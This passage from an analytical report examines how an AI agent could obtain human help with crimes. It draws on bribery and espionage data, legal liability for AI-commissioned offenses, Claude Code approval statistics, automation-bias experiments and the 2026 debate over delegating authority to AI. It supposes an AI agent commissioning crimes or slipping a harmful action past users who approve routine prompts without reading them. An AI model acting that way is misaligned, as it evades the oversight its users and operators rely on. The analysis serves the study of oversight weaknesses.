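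The share of agents who accepted bribes is unknown because neither side has disclosed how many the criminals approached. TaskUs dismissed 226 people at the site in January 2025. Two out of 226 would be just under 1 percent, which matches the consent rate assumed in the accomplice calculation, but the lawsuit alleges that far more than two were involved. Coinbase's letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, says that its monitoring detected the misuse, while TaskUs says that it reported the activity to Coinbase. Neither company says it learned of the misuse from an agent who refused a bribe and told a manager. If the lawsuit is right that recruitment went on for months, agents who refuse such offers may report them less often than employers would hope.

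### Money as a motive for espionage

Spying on one's own government is harder to ask of someone than selling customer data, since it can lead to life in prison. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. For each period, the table gives the share of these offenders whose only or main motive was the one listed. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States.

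| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about a job | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wanting to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Money was the main motive for about half of the 209 spies, far below the 95 percent estimated for sabotage recruits in Poland. This makes sense because spies need access to secrets, and most people with access already have a salary and a career to protect. Some would betray their employer only for a cause or out of anger, so an AI could not recruit them with money alone.

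Spies who wanted money did not always get it. Of the 50 who began spying after 1989 and whose payments are on record, 34 received nothing. Many of the unpaid spies in the whole study were caught before they could hand anything over, and others never asked for money.

Sixty percent of the spies in the latest group volunteered, while foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter and friends or relatives recruited the rest. For anyone seeking secrets, being easy for volunteers to find may matter more than being good at persuading strangers. Relying on volunteers also avoids the refusals and reports in the accomplice calculation.

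A few spies were wrong about whom they were helping. A Pentagon weapons analyst sold classified information to a friend who told him it would go to Taiwan, when it was going to China. The analyst knew he could go to jail, so he still knew he was committing a crime. But the lie may have made the betrayal easier to accept, because Taiwan is friendly to the United States.

The study has weaknesses that particularly affect its findings about money as a motive. Herbig's team had to infer motives from published sources, and spies often give a flattering account of themselves after their arrest. The study includes only people the authorities identified, and a spy with unexplained cash may be easier to find than one who acts from conviction. The most recent group also includes more leakers and people who broke export laws, so part of the apparent decline in money as a motive may come from counting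 different crimes.

### Who is liable when an AI agent commissions the crime

In all these cases, a human organizer was guilty too, even if the police could not reach him. Krook considers five scenarios in which the organizer is an AI agent, including one where the agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal and one where the user hides his identity. For each, he asks whether the user, the agent, its developer and the person it hired would be liable under British law.

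Only one of the 20 outcomes is clear liability, for a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what someone knew, intended or neglected to do, and in nine the party is not liable.

The nine outcomes without liability make the gap look wider than it is. Five of them are for the AI agent itself, which the law treats as property and so cannot convict in any scenario. People and companies escape liability in only four of their 15 outcomes. The person the agent hired is liable in all five scenarios if he knew about the crime.

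English courts can convict a helper who knew only the "essential matters" of the offense, and deliberately avoiding questions may count as knowledge. An arsonist who did not know who was paying him would still be guilty if the client turned out to be an AI. Courts already convict helpers while the organizers remain abroad, as they did with the American hosts.

The main gap in the criminal law concerns people who help with a crime unknowingly. This is the easiest kind of help for an AI to obtain and the hardest for the law to punish. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. If an AI agent had planned the poisoning without its user's knowledge, no person would be in the husband's position, and perhaps nobody would be guilty of murder.

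Krook's proposed reforms would make users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks of AI agents, even without criminal intent, and could make it an offense to deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards. They could also make a developer liable for large-scale harm to society, with its policies and testing serving as evidence of the company's state of mind. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, because an agent can be copied or restarted and has no body to imprison.

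Making hired workers liable without intent seems the hardest of these to justify. Someone an AI agent pays to photograph a glacier has no practical way to find out why, so a conviction would punish bad luck. Krook also suggests a milder duty to take reasonable care, under which someone who accepted a huge, unexplained transfer of money for an agent would be at fault. That duty would have covered the man in the Oregon fraud if an AI had been instructing him, without exposing every courier to liability.

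Krook also uses as a model a British law that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for the harm it causes. Under a similar rule, an owner who knew that an agent was dangerous would be responsible for what it did after escaping his control. But an agent may behave well until it commissions a crime, and the owner could then truthfully say he had no warning. How much warning owners get depends on how closely they watch their agents, which usage records partly show.

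## Usage records: approving and delegating without checking

The owner of an AI agent can monitor it by approving each of its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to prompt the user for this approval by default, though users could switch the prompts off. Approving a prompt takes little effort and is at level 2 of the compliance scale. Letting the agent run without prompts is at level 1, where a person only has to let something happen.

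### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the winter of 2025–26, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds figures published in August 2026. In the table, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 97% | Permission prompts that users approved |
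| 39% | Plans that users rejected when the agent proposed one |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that began with the prompts switched off |
| About 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions in which every action went ahead without manual approval, for users with under 50 sessions and users with about 750 |
| 5%, rising to about 9% | Turns that the user interrupted, for users with about 10 sessions and for more experienced users |
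| 73% | Actions by agents built on Anthropic's models that seemed to involve a person in some way |

The 97 percent approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands and "yes" is usually the right answer. Users pushed back much more often on plans, which give them something to judge. But a user may reject a plan because he prefers a different design, so the 39 percent pushback rate is weak evidence of whether he would notice a danger.

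Anthropic interprets the growth in automatic approval as trust that builds with use. Some of the growth may instead occur because people who like to delegate are probably more likely to reach their 750th session.

The 73 percent is an upper bound because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded a person as involved when no one was. The share of actions with a person involved was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, so people were less involved where the work was hardest to follow. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions, that is about 8,000, though some may have been tests.

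### A dangerous command among routine ones

A better test of attention is to insert a request that people should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

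The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly, but the gap is too large for that interest to explain much of it.

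In the earlier calculation about knowing accomplices, 1 percent of people agreed to help. Here 86 percent approved, so an agent would get ten approvals from about 12 requests. People who approve a command without reading it don't know there is anything to report. The one or two people who refused might watch the agent much more closely afterwards, but only if they suspected the command was more than a mistake.

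### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice. The testers who approved the dangerous command made an error of commission. An owner who assumes all is well because his agent has reported no problem may be making an error of omission.

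Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission with a task that had a right answer. Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

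In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. The cadets did so less often. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). This difference hardly affected the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. A simpler explanation for part of it could be that people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

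People can also wrongly reject a system's output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Rates of following wrong advice

The best-known recent experiments found a far higher rate than 9 percent. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

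In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
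|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of the people who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. Bad advice led people to miss about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

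The 9 percent understates the loss because it seems to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the many in which the advice was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports its results as a share of all trials. Medical experts judged with an AI's help whether tumor cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They dropped a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and corrected a mistake of their own in another 29. If Shaw and Nave's results are counted the same way, with the chatbot wrong about half the time, the loss is also about 7 percent of all puzzles. The three studies therefore disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

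Automation bias still depends on who is doing the task and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did something like their real work. The testers who approved dangerous commands resemble the online workers in having no stake. Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, as Kaiser's cost model would predict.

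### Delegation without a change of mind

None of these people had to change their opinion of AI, or of any goal the AI might have. Users surveyed before and after a Claude Code session would probably report the same attitudes, even though they had given the agent permission to do more. The attitude–behavior gap therefore does little to limit this kind of help.

People delegate to AI because it gets them better results. Shaw and Nave's participants got about 51 percent of the puzzles right with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 percent compared with 65. People using a much more reliable system will have even less reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

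So the better an AI is at ordinary work, the less its users check what it does, which usually does them no harm. But an AI that needed approval for one harmful action could get it from people who had good reasons for approving the previous thousand.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about how far this delegation should go. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If Ball is right, industry leaders can go along with a handover without approving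 of it.

On November 25, the news site Axios reported that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed people who said that some employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cites a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

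Rival executives argued against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman signed on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

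Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view is mixed. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks some deployments may have to slow down while people adapt to job losses, and that AI should perhaps not build its own successors too autonomously. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

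The two sides nearly agree on who should govern. They still have to settle whether delegating tasks can be kept separate from delegating government, and the usage records give some reason to doubt it. Suppose an official approves 97 percent of the decisions that an AI drafts and reads few of them. Formally the official still governs, and each approval looks like one finished task. To draw his line, Amodei would have to specify how much an official must read for a decision to be the official's own, and his rivals' statements don't specify this either.

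### Taking permission back

Permission is easier to withdraw than most kinds of help. A Claude Code user who has delegated before isn't obliged to do so again and can switch manual approval back on with a few keystrokes, whereas an employee who has copied a confidential file can't undo that.

Withdrawing permission requires someone to notice a reason and to be able to do the work without the system. Shaw and Nave mention studies of doctors whose unaided diagnoses got worse after they had relied repeatedly on AI during endoscopies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People in that position could still formally revoke an AI's authority but would have little idea when to do so.

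The rise in interruptions, from 5 percent of turns to about 9, is the most encouraging of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that they do not intervene much more often, and over 90 percent of their turns still finish without interruption. Not all interruptions are supervision. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering.

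People can check more closely when they have a reason to. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, small cash bonuses and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Feedback like that is rare outside a laboratory. A manager, for example, may not learn for months that an approval was a mistake. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that these reviews work better when they are rare than when they follow 50 routine prompts.

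Important decisions also tend to need more than one signature. If five reviewers worked independently and each had the testers' 13.6 percent chance of catching a dangerous request, at least one would catch it about 52 percent of the time. If each had a 50 percent chance, that figure would be 97 percent. Real reviewers are seldom independent, since the fifth person to sign may assume the other four have read the document, and all five may have asked the same AI to summarize it.
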